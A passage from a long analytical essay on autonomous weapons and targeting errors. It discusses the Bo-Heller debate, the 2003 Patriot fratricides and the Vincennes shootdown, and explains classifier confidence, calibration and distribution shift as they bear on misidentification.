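Heller compares an autonomous weapon with a tired and frightened soldier, while Sharkey compares it with a soldier who understands the people in front of him. A third view is that both comparisons are mistaken, because armies seldom choose between a person and a machine. They usually combine the two, so on this view they should be judged by how often a person and machine together attack the wrong people.

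In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a reply to Heller, the international lawyer Marta Bo (2025) argues that human errors are becoming hard to separate from machine errors. (AWS stands for autonomous weapon systems.) Larry Lewis and Paul Scharre make related arguments from military practice. Lewis has analysed American military operations for the research organisation CNA, and Scharre is the weapons expert whose example of a runaway gun Dawes borrows.

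### Errors with several authors

Bo begins with the people who shape a machine before it is used. Programmers set its parameters, workers label the examples it learns from, and others decide how to test it. Their assumptions end up in the target profile. Bo notes that some targeting software treats regular changes of phone number as one of several signs that a person is a combatant. A fighter might change numbers to avoid being traced, but a refugee might also change numbers by buying a new SIM card at each stop. If the software flags the refugee, it has applied its rule correctly, and whoever thought the rule was sound is at least partly responsible for the mistake.

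Machines also shape what people believe, because software that proposes targets affects what an officer looks at and expects to see. Sparrow and Adam Henschke, whom Bo cites, contrast the "centaur", in which a person directs several robots, with the "minotaur", in which an AI directs many people. Bo thinks the people who used the Gospel and Lavender, two Israeli decision-support systems, had little thinking left to do because the software nominated and ranked the targets. She thinks the potential for error is even greater with these systems than with autonomous weapons, given the speed and scale of the work.

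A shoot-down in Iraq shows that many people can contribute to one wrong shot. On 2 April 2003, two US Navy jets returning from bombing Baghdad flew into an area covered by Patriot air-defence missiles. According to Lewis's paper for CNA (2018), an early-warning aircraft had already reported them as friendly, but the Patriot system listed them as unknown and then classified the leading jet as a ballistic missile heading for the area it was defending. The operator had not been following the available information and switched the launchers to their operating mode without examining the track. A few seconds later the system fired automatically, killing the pilot.

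Lewis traces the error well beyond the computer and the operator. Planners had placed the missiles there without setting up corridors for friendly aircraft to fly home through. The early-warning crew had not worked with the missile crews towards a shared understanding of the situation. Army training had not stressed checking radar against other information, and nobody consulted a higher headquarters that might have known more. A different choice at any of these points might have saved the pilot.

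A Patriot also destroyed a British Tornado in the same war, killing both crew members. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Royal Air Force's inquiry blamed a combination of factors, including how the system classified targets, the rules for firing, the battery's autonomous operation, and the Tornado not broadcasting its identity.

Many people can contribute to an error even when no machine chooses the target. In 1994 American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Someone on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller on the same plane who was talking to the fighter pilots did not know. According to Technology and Society, one investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident. A tally of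 human and machine errors could count this as one human error or as 130, and neither number would help an army prevent a similar accident.

### Forced errors

Bo borrows the term "forced error" from Jonathan Kwik's *Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies* (2024), a legal study of how commanders can keep control of such weapons. A forced error is a real human mistake that may directly cause the disaster, but that earlier faults in the system made inevitable.

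Suppose the checkpoint gun now needs a guard's permission to fire. Its designers have given him a screen that shows only the words "hostile vehicle", and he has three seconds to answer. His orders are to approve unless he has evidence that the gun is wrong. If he approves an attack on the father's car, an investigator could call it human error. But a more careful guard would have had the same information, so replacing him would not prevent the same mistake.

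A count of machine errors would leave out the Belgrade embassy bombing because the weapon went where people had sent it.

Some investigators already look for causes beyond the last person's mistake. In *Going beyond 'human error'* (2018), Andrew Miranda examined 95 severe naval aviation incidents for outside influences on so-called human error. One influence he found was sensory misperception, as when a pilot loses track of which way is up. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a similar point about military AI in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). It regards brittle or opaque software as a design problem rather than an operator's problem, and thinks users can do little to improve the conditions for oversight once a system is in the field. It wants Congress to require developers to document known failures before they win a contract.

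"Inevitable" is a high bar, though. The Patriot operator could have seen information identifying the jets as friendly. His training made the mistake more likely, but he could still have avoided it, so Kwik's definition probably doesn't cover him. A bad system can be partly to blame for an error even if it didn't make the error inevitable.

### Why Bo distrusts accuracy figures

Bo thinks human and machine errors would be difficult to compare even if someone could separate them. States have not agreed on how many errors are too many, and she finds no settled answer to whether a weapon that is wrong 50 or 70 per cent of the time would be inherently indiscriminate. There is no agreed benchmark for human error either, because statistics on soldiers' targeting errors are lacking and militaries keep much of what they know secret.

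Because of distribution shift, a system's accuracy on one sample of data may also be a poor guide to its accuracy in new circumstances, such as on a road that fills with fleeing families once the front line moves. The accuracy figure may also leave out false positives. Developers have to train and test a system on what it should not attack as well as what it should, and Bo says they do not always do so.

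Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that soldiers have the same problem. No army can train them for every circumstance, so a good record in exercises is little guarantee of how they will perform in combat. An army can train a machine in far more situations, and it cannot give recruits a realistic fear of death. Heller also thinks more is known about the human benchmark than Bo suggests, because psychologists have studied decisions under stress and there are extensive statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot.

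Training and testing are imperfect for both people and machines, but extra training helps a machine only if the training scenes resemble those it will meet. Shooting statistics mostly measure whether soldiers hit what they aim at, while the dispute here is about people who choose the wrong target.

### Safeguards long before the trigger

Lewis found that many participants in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons believed human control over the final shot would solve the problem. He thinks a focus on the final shot leaves out most of the chances to prevent a mistake, and he bases this on what American and allied forces learned in Afghanistan.

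In May 2009 at least 26 civilians died in an incident at Bala Balouk, by American estimates. General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the international force, then changed how his troops planned operations. They spent more effort learning what normal life in a place looked like, so they would be less likely to mistake it for hostile activity. They also positioned snipers beforehand to reduce the need for artillery and bombs. Soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure, and the force caused fewer civilian casualties over time. CNA reports that the changes did not appear to hinder the force's missions and that the force's own losses did not rise. Because the force made several changes at once, it is hard to tell how much each one helped.

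Drones had the opposite result in Afghanistan, where one study found that they had ten times the rate of civilian casualty incidents of manned aircraft, even though their cameras and small weapons should have made them safer. Lewis blames a complicated chain of command and poor sharing of information. He also thinks that the drones' reputation for precision made the forces using them complacent, leaving their procedures inadequate. He notes that the finding applies to one period and setting, and does not give the counts behind it. People were flying these drones remotely, so the study can't show how accurate an autonomous weapon would be. But it suggests that an army can adopt a more precise weapon and still hit more civilians.

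Lewis makes a similar point with early self-driving cars. A 2015 study found them five times more likely than ordinary cars to be in a crash, though they were never at fault. They followed the rules of the road but failed to anticipate drivers who didn't. Those figures are too old to be a good guide to today's cars, but a count of the early cars' own errors would have been zero despite the crashes. Lewis thinks a weapon that follows the law of war could likewise be involved in avoidable deaths.

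He therefore proposes a "safety net" across the whole targeting process, with the person at the trigger as only one part of it. Troops would wait when they could and check for civilians they had not yet seen. Governments would oversee which weapons their forces bought and how they used them, and engineers would develop new tests for systems whose behaviour changes over time. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents*, a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), also suggests that teaming people with machines would not be enough on its own to prevent unintended harm.

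### Choosing where to use the weapon

Another safeguard is to keep the weapon away from places where it could easily go wrong. Lewis suggests starting under water and in air defence, where civilians are rare or easy to identify, and learning from those uses before trying harder ones. Wood and colleagues observe that one can rarely tell from the system alone whether its use is permissible, and that the context and the limits on its use usually matter more.

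One reason to judge people and machines together is that a weapon's reliability depends on who uses it and where. The philosopher Nathan Wood, in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, points out that a rifle may jam more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest. A trained marine who keeps sand out of it may still get better results in the desert than a novice in a laboratory.

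Wood's other example is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radio signals much like the Harpy. If one destroyed a civilian radar near an airport, Wood would call its misbehavior predictable and blame the people who used it there.

Missile defence at sea, which the Phalanx provides, is the favourable case for automation, because the ship needs it most there and little can confuse the system.

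But air defence is not always so simple, as the Patriot shoot-downs show. The sky near Karbala held friendly jets as well as possible missiles, and return corridors would have helped to keep them apart. Planners can reduce this kind of uncertainty, and an enemy can increase it, for instance by attacking from among fishing boats.

### What a commander should do

A commander may accept all this and still not know whether to use the weapon. If she must choose between posting the gun and posting six guards at a barrier, it does not help her to know that many people contribute to errors and that there is no agreed benchmark.

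Heller raises this objection against Bo because rejecting the comparison altogether could mean accepting more civilian deaths. He would compare weapons with soldiers separately for each combat situation, and he puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon. He expects some states, particularly less powerful ones, to use these weapons as direct replacements for soldiers, and gives Ukraine as an example.

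The best approach is to compare the whole process with and without the machine. Wood argues that we should compare people using conventional weapons with people using autonomous ones. An army could run some checkpoints with an autonomous gun, along with the crew, orders and repair team it would normally have, and run similar checkpoints with guards alone. It would then count the innocent people shot and the attackers missed at each. Nobody would have to decide whether the programmer or the guard was at fault for a death, because every death would count against the whole arrangement used at that checkpoint.

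Lewis wants governments to make such comparisons in real operations, and the drone study suggests that military records can sometimes support them. An army can also compare more than two arrangements. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (CNAS, 2016) compares autonomous weapons with equivalent ones that keep a person in the loop, and warns that a failure could have far greater consequences without that person. The checkpoint gun might kill fewer innocent drivers than guards do, but more than it would if a guard had to approve each shot. Requiring approval might instead make things worse, because, as Heller points out, people sometimes overrule a machine that is right.

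A trial like this would not remove all of Bo's worries. Researchers would still have to measure how often guards alone shoot the wrong people, and a result from one set of roads might not hold on another. The trial also would not settle who should answer for a death. But the commander could act on the result by using the gun only on roads like those in the trial and with the same crew and orders.

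Bo and Heller agree more here than the titles of their articles suggest. Bo wants to know how armies combine people and machines, and what the consequences are. Heller agrees that this needs examining, and says only evidence can show whether targeting software helps or hampers its users.

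## How a machine comes to act on a wrong picture

To understand how a weapon and its crew go wrong, it helps to follow one attack through the machine, because counting the deaths at a set of checkpoints would show only how often they go wrong.

A loitering munition searching a valley for mobile rocket launchers on a winter evening might fly over a lorry that has stopped at the roadside while carrying steel pipes to a village. The munition's software goes through six stages before the warhead explodes, and each stage relies almost entirely on the output of the previous one.

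### From the camera to the warhead

The first stage is sensing. From this height each pixel covers about 25 centimetres of ground, so a ten-metre lorry is 40 pixels long and each pipe is roughly one pixel wide. Branches hide part of the cab. The thermal camera measures heat, so it does not show the water company's name painted on the door. The camera is working properly, but later stages cannot recover details it did not record.

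In the next stage, detection, the software draws a box around each patch of the image that seems to contain an object. It boxes the lorry but misses the driver and his mate, who are standing under a tree. The later stages examine only the boxes, so the machine's picture of the valley leaves out the two men.

Classification gives each box a label and a confidence score. A lorry carrying a row of parallel tubes looks much like a rocket launcher, and the software labels it "launcher, 94 per cent". The label doesn't show that the light was poor and the cab was hidden, which might have made a person doubt it.

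The software then tracks the object from frame to frame and combines its findings with other reports. Tracking can fail when two vehicles pass under a bridge and the software attaches the history of one to the other. The other reports can be out of date. For example, a radio intercept may have correctly placed a launcher in a valley an hour ago, but the launcher has since left.

If a second drone also reports a launcher by the road, its report adds very little when both drones run the same software on similar images, because if one mistakes a lorry for a launcher, the other usually will too. If their mistakes were independent, and each drone mistook 5 per cent of lorries for launchers, both would be wrong about the same lorry only once in 400 times.

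The fifth stage compares the result with the target profile. This profile requires a launcher identified with more than 90 per cent confidence, inside the assigned area, with no people within 50 metres. The lorry meets all three conditions. The profile may be quite sensible, but the information reaching it is wrong, unlike at the checkpoint, where the gun measured the father's car correctly and the profile was at fault.

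The last step is release. If the dive takes 20 seconds and the driver sets off at 50 kilometres an hour as it begins, he will be nearly 280 metres down the road when it ends, perhaps among houses. A munition that stops tracking during the dive will hit the place where the lorry was, while one that keeps tracking can follow the lorry but may also lock on to something else nearby. In his paper for CNAS, Scharre measures the danger of such a failure partly by the time between the system first going wrong and somebody being able to correct it. Nobody is watching this attack, so the error can't be corrected before impact.

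### The Tornado

Errors passed along a similar chain in the two Patriot shoot-downs of 2003. The Patriot's computer can classify objects without a camera or a neural network. According to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*, it sorts them into aircraft, anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radars) and ballistic missiles by their speed, trajectory, altitude and response to an electronic challenge called identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft should send back a coded reply.

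On 22 March a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, gives the fullest public account of why it happened.

The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Its programmers had based the criteria for that class on the many such missiles available around the world, which made them very broad, and a jet descending towards its base met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

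The Tornado also failed to reply to the IFF challenge. The inquiry concluded that its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments may not have shown. The airmen therefore had no reason to follow the procedures for flying without it. The battery could send the encrypted challenge but did not have the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The computer treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, although a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would not reply either.

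The soldiers in the battery saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown the object was friendly. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

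US Central Command also investigated and, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence. The British inquiry blamed a wider range of factors, including the planning of the airspace. The British account seems better, because transponders will sometimes fail and the other safeguards should have allowed for that.

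An early classification error can make one of those safeguards useless. Captain Ben Martinez, an Army battery commander, told FlightGlobal that if an aircraft in a flight corridor had no working IFF, it counted as unknown and could not be engaged. But that rule does not protect an aircraft that the computer has already classified as a missile.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby to allow a second look before anything fired. Eleven days later, a Patriot still shot down an American F/A-18. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years and studied both accidents for the Army, explains in *Patriot Wars* why the order did not prevent this.

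The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. When a missile track appeared, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but keeping the launchers on standby was all that had stopped the system from firing, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

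Accounts differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command concluded that two batteries and the command post had all mistaken the jet for a missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Central Command's summary did not explain how they could have confused an aircraft with something so much faster. Hawley writes that the radar showed a missile that did not exist, a false track that investigators later traced to electromagnetic interference. The interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, switched on its own seeker, and found the F/A-18.

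Hawley's version explains more, and it fits what a television reporter saw before the invasion. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) describes living with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait whose screens repeatedly showed missiles that did not exist. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot, and they told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. A battery in Jordan had already had the same problem, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Investigators may never settle the matter, because none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

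On either account, the units misled one another. Each new report of the track made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", according to Central Command's summary. Like the two drones over the valley, the batteries used similar equipment in similar conditions, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

Riggs had left the battery by the night of the accident, so he relies on unnamed sources for what its crew saw. They told him that the screen showed a missile tracked by several batteries, launched from Iraq and predicted to hit the crew's position. The track did not look like any of the false ones they had learned to distrust. Another page of the display would have shown whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked it.

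About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen also showed the second F/A-18 as a missile. That crew had an order to launch, but they had more time, and their officers used it to study the flight data and held fire. The next day the first battery's radar displayed fifteen missiles at once. By then its commanders no longer trusted the system, and they did not shoot. Sources told Riggs that these tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

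An Army board later decided that the battalion officer had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight. If Riggs's sources are right, some of the evidence was available, but a crew needed to know to check it and have time to do so.

### The war the Patriot was set up for

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating methods were a poor match for the war. They were largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days the Patriots had to engage only nine ballistic missiles, while about 41,000 coalition flights crossed the battlefield. The panel counted eight of the nine interceptions as successes and the other as a probable success.

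Two other assumptions failed. Commanders relied on IFF even though its encrypted mode had performed badly in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. People also tended to assume that the different air-defence systems shared data and matched up their tracks, but a battery could be "very much alone". Pilots had poor information too. In a third incident, an American aircrew mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

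Hawley traces the automatic mode back to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Very little else flies there, and its designers could accept a high risk of mistakes in a nuclear war. The Patriot works lower down, in air crowded with friendly aircraft. The Army's guidance when it first fielded the Patriot in 1984 was not to use the automatic mode at all. That changed after 1991, when the mode seemed to work well against Iraqi Scud missiles. In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on it.

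The Army has since changed its rules. By about 2020, according to Brookings, its manual allowed crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, while they typically still engaged ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. Automatic engagement makes sense for ballistic missiles, since people can seldom react to them fast enough. But the computer had put both of the 2003 tracks in the two classes that remain automatic, so the new rule would protect a jet only if the computer first recognised it as a jet. Hawley reports that training now covers incidents like those of 2003, but that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

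### Why a classifier can be confident and wrong

Investigators could read the Patriot's criteria afterwards and say which were too broad. A neural network, such as the one in the imaginary munition, forms its own criteria from labelled pictures, and they are spread over a vast number of numerical settings that nobody can read in the same way. Wood and Rebera add that engineers may retrain such a model every few weeks or months, so a new version may replace the old one before anyone has finished reviewing it.

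The network's stated confidence is also easy to misread. A typical classifier first gives a raw score to each class it knows. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into percentages:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score for class $i$, $p_i$ is the resulting confidence, and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. The denominator adds up the exponentials of the scores for every class the network can output, so the confidences sum to one.

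In this example, the munition's network can classify objects only as launchers, tanks or cars. The table gives invented scores for a clear picture of a real launcher and for the lorry carrying pipes.

| Class | Score for the launcher | Confidence | Score for the pipe lorry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 4 | 93.6% | 1 | 93.6% |
| Tank | 1 | 4.7% | −2 | 4.7% |
| Car | 0 | 1.7% | −3 | 1.7% |

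For the real launcher, the three exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1. They add up to 58.3, and 54.6 is 93.6 per cent of that. The lorry does not look much like anything the network was trained on, so each of its scores is three points lower. But softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, which are the same for both vehicles, so the confidence for the lorry is also 93.6 per cent.

The network has no class for lorries and no "none of these" option, so it has to divide 100 per cent among launcher, tank and car. The lorry looks more like a launcher than a tank or a car, so "launcher" gets 94 per cent. That figure shows only that "launcher" fits far better than the other two classes, not that the object is 94 per cent likely to be a launcher.

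An unfamiliar object, such as a lorry full of parallel tubes, can also get a high raw score if the network has learned to detect that pattern. Engineers can add an "other" class and train it on lorries, tractors and buses. This helps with those vehicles, and perhaps with similar objects, but nobody can photograph everything that might be on a road in wartime.

### When the stated confidence stops meaning anything

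Calibration is how well a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated classifier labels 100 objects, each with 90 per cent confidence, about 90 of the labels will be correct. A classifier can be accurate without being well calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a weather forecaster who gives a 50 per cent chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on half of all days, is well calibrated but not very accurate.

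A standard remedy for overconfidence is to divide all the raw scores by the same number before applying softmax. Dividing the launcher's scores by two turns 4, 1 and 0 into 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 94 to 74 per cent. The order of the classes does not change, so the classifier makes the same mistakes with lower confidence. Engineers choose the number by checking the classifier against pictures whose contents they know, so the remedy works for similar pictures but may fail under distribution shift, when conditions change.

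*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Defense One's original 2021 report, describes an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program that performed well in perfect conditions. Its performance fell sharply after a subtle change, when the data came from a different sensor with a different angle of view. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program estimated its accuracy at 90 per cent when it was really about 25 per cent. A commander who trusted that estimate would have expected 10 mistakes in every 100 targets the program named, when there would have been about 75.

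"It was confidently wrong," Simpson said, according to a later Military Times article. The article says the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", a stronger claim than Defense One's, which described an experiment. The figures come from the Air Force, not an outside tester, though an organisation has little reason to invent its own failure. They show that a program's confidence can far exceed its accuracy, but not how often this happens, and they are weak evidence of how accurate recognition software is in 2026.

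Another set of older figures, reported by Bloomberg in 2024, compares software with human analysts. The software was used in Maven, a Pentagon programme that finds military objects in drone and satellite images. It identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for the analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions. These figures also come from press reports rather than a published independent test. They suggest that the software of the time made about two and a half times as many mistakes as the analysts. But bad weather hides vehicles from people as well, so a fair comparison in those conditions would require analysts' scores on the same images.

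Better networks will lose less accuracy when conditions change, but they cannot remove the cause of this loss, argues Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher quoted by Brookings, because a battlefield will always be more varied than the data engineers use to build and test a system.

### Noticing that something is unfamiliar

Engineers can also try to make the software detect when an object is unlike anything in its training data, so that the weapon holds fire. One method checks the raw scores before softmax discards their size. In the table, the launcher's top score is 4 and the lorry's is 1, so a rule that rejected any object scoring below 3 would have spared the lorry. Another method measures how closely the network's internal description of an object resembles its descriptions of the training examples. A third runs several separately trained networks and treats disagreement among them as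 a warning.

All of these can help, especially with objects that look nothing like those in the training pictures. But each needs a cut-off. A strict cut-off will make the weapon ignore real launchers in odd light, while a loose one will make it attack some lorries. Engineers have to set the cut-off by testing unfamiliar objects they have thought of, and the weapon may meet others. If the network gives the pipes a high score because they look like launch tubes, the first method will miss the problem. Several networks trained on the same pictures may also agree on a wrong answer.

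These methods don't help when a familiar object has an unfamiliar meaning. The father's car at the checkpoint is an ordinary car, and any network's training data would have included thousands like it.

The weapon also needs something safe to do when the alarm goes off. The munition over the valley can circle again or fly away. A Patriot crew may die if the system holds fire when a real missile is seconds from impact, so an army setting the cut-off for missile defence will probably accept more mistakes.

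### Recognition over Ukraine

The war in Ukraine makes distribution shift worse because both sides cause it on purpose. Crews hide their vehicles under nets and cut branches, and some Russian crews have welded metal sheds over their tanks to protect them from drones. A network trained on pictures of uncovered tanks may mistake such a tank for a barn or miss it altogether, which is a false negative. Retraining the network on new pictures can fix this until crews change how their vehicles look again, but it can also cause false positives. If the network learns that a moving metal shed is a tank, the weapon may become more likely to attack a farm trailer with a tin roof.

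Thermal cameras work in darkness and can pick out a warm engine under thin cover, but they introduce other errors. A tank that has stood all night with its engine off may be nearly as cold as the ground. A tractor that has just finished work is hot, and so is a stove inside a dummy vehicle. At a distance the image is often a bright blob with little shape, and it mostly lacks the details that separate a military lorry from a civilian one, such as colour and markings. A network trained on daylight pictures therefore cannot simply be used on thermal images at night.

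Aero Center and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said that they always leave the decision to strike to a human operator. Matviyuk, whom the article quotes, says that the operator's command is there "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow". No independent observer in the article confirms the companies' account of how people use their products. The account also covers who orders the strike, not how often the software recognises the right target.

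Claims about such drones' hit rates need the same care. If an operator marks a vehicle and the software follows it for the last few hundred metres, the operator has identified the target and the software has only tracked it. A high hit rate then shows that the drone reliably reaches whatever the operator marked. If the operator marked a farmer's lorry by mistake, striking it would still count as a hit.

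## How often soldiers misjudge, and why

An operator can mark a farmer's lorry as a target by mistake, but nobody has a good figure for how often people make such mistakes, as Bo complained. CNA gives two related figures, which are shares of casualties, not error rates. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and friendly fire caused 17 per cent of American casualties in the main phase of the 2003 war in Iraq.

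### What the two figures count

CNA estimates that soldiers misidentifying civilians as the enemy accounts for about half of civilian casualties, but it gives no source. Soldiers also cause collateral damage, when they correctly fire at the enemy and hit civilians nearby. Lewis had earlier called misidentification the primary cause in Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a paper for the American Joint Staff. There he cited the Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), a study he had worked on. The Pentagon blacked out that study's casualty charts before releasing it, so outsiders can't check what share of casualties came from misidentification.

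The share of civilian casualties caused by misidentification can also rise while soldiers' judgement stays the same. Suppose an army injures or kills 100 civilians in a year, 50 through misidentification and 50 through collateral damage. If smaller bombs cut the collateral casualties to 25 the next year and misidentification still causes 50, its share will rise from half to two thirds.

The 17 per cent figure is the share of American casualties, 19 of 109, that came from their own side's fire. It excludes civilians, and it depends on how many casualties the enemy inflicted as well as on the soldiers' mistakes. If the Iraqis had inflicted 180 casualties instead of 90, the same 19 would have been less than 10 per cent of the total.

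Because the total is so small, a single incident can also make up much of it. At Nasiriyah on 23 March 2003, American A-10 aircraft attacked a company of Marines at least eight times because the pilots had heard that no friendly forces were north of a bridge. According to CNA, they killed at least ten Marines, which would be more than half of the 19. The total presumably also includes the Navy pilot whom a Patriot missile killed near Karbala, a death in which a machine played a large part.

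### The decisions nobody recorded

Calculating an error rate requires knowing how many mistakes people made and how many chances they had to make one. If checkpoint guards shoot three innocent drivers in a year, that is one for every 100 cars if 300 came through, but one for every 100,000 if 300,000 did.

The 2010 study shows how hard it is to find the second number. It examined 43 reports from Afghanistan of what the military calls escalation of force, in which soldiers move from signals to warning shots to lethal fire. Someone had shown clear hostile intent at the outset, for example by throwing rocks, in only four cases. In the other 39, the soldiers were trying to work out whether there was a threat, and 34 of these incidents ended in civilian casualties.

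The researchers chose 36 of the 43 incidents because a civilian was hurt, and they had no figure for the drivers who stopped when warned. The 87 per cent figure therefore does not show how often soldiers at checkpoints misjudge people.

The same study quotes older figures from Iraq. Over six months in 2005, forces there reported 1,524 such incidents, in which they injured 488 Iraqi civilians and killed 139, or about two casualties for every five incidents. These figures also leave out drivers who saw the sign and slowed down in time, and they do not show how many of those who kept coming were attackers.

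Lewis's comparison of drones with manned aircraft in Afghanistan came closer to a rate. According to Common Dreams (2013), he used military data from mid-2010 to mid-2011 and compared the two "per engagement". The military therefore had the data to calculate what share of attacks were harmful. But Geographical Imaginations (2013) reported that it published only the study's executive summary and kept the rest classified. Even this rate leaves out cases where a crew watched a suspicious vehicle and decided not to attack.

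Missed targets are even harder to count. If guards let a bomber through, the attack usually reveals their mistake, but a fighter who passes for a farmer and walks home will not appear in any report.

Simulators can fill gaps in these records, because the designers of a shoot-or-don't-shoot exercise know which people on the screen are armed and can count every decision, including decisions to hold fire. But exercises cannot reproduce the fear of death, as Heller pointed out, so an error rate measured in one may not apply in an ambush.

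### Civilians recorded as enemy dead

The count of mistakes is also incomplete. "We don't do body counts," said General Tommy Franks, who led the invasion of Afghanistan (quoted in Type Investigations, 2013). The international force there began tracking civilian casualties only in 2008, and reluctantly. Lewis dates the first reliable numbers to 2009, the eighth year of the war, and found no Defense Department assessment for the main combat phase in Iraq. Even for later years, *Recounting the Dead* (Shortland, Sari and Nader, 2017) found a lack of data-driven analysis beyond the annual reports.

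Misidentifications also tend to go undetected. A soldier who mistakes a farmer for a fighter and kills him will report a dead fighter, and the error is discovered only if somebody checks. That is often impossible after an air strike with no troops on the ground.

Official counts seem to be too low. In a later study of drone strikes in Pakistan, Lewis concluded that the American government was underestimating civilian casualties there, according to Just Security's *New study may explode some myths about drones*. Duck of Minerva (2014) adds that the official figures were significantly lower than those of non-governmental organisations, and that Lewis attributed the gap to institutional culture and estimation methods. Outside counts can be wrong too, since a witness may have reasons to call a dead fighter a civilian. Lewis's conclusion is still some evidence of an undercount, because he had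 spent years working with the military's own data.

### The airliner over the Persian Gulf

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. About seven minutes later, the *Vincennes* hit it with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew thought the airliner was an F-14 fighter descending to attack them. Because the ship's computers had recorded their data, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could compare what the crew believed with what the system showed.

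The first mistake involved IFF, the electronic challenge that the Patriot crews later relied on. The airliner was sending a civilian code. A sailor selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but his equipment stayed set to pick up replies from the area around the airport. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground that was sending a code the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced an F-14, and another sailor labeled the airliner "F-14" on the large display.

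The crew of the USS Vincennes had good reasons to expect an Iranian fighter. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, its fighters had flown during a naval battle in April, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. A sailor checked the airline schedule but, according to Cox (2018) in *The Fog of War*, missed Iran Air Flight 655, partly because the room was dark, the time zones were confusing and the aircraft had left 27 minutes late.

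Captain Will Rogers learned of the aircraft less than four minutes before he decided to fire. One of his two main guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply to aim the other that equipment was falling in the control room. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, his air-defence adviser wanted to shoot. Rogers waited because it was emitting no radar signals that would confirm it was a fighter.

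Then crew members began to report that it was coming down. The table compares the system's data with what some of them later remembered.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Height in the ship's system (feet) | What a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 10,000 and climbing | height decreasing |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 feet |
| 12 | about 12,400 | a drop of 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
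| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 feet |

Some of these memories were probably formed afterwards. The investigators traced one recollection of 7,800 feet to the airliner's height 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when it was falling into the sea. But a petty officer did report a descent before the launch. He called it out over the internal radio at every opportunity, and by the end he was yelling. The adviser passed this on to Rogers without looking at his own screen, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said. The large displays Rogers was watching could not show height.

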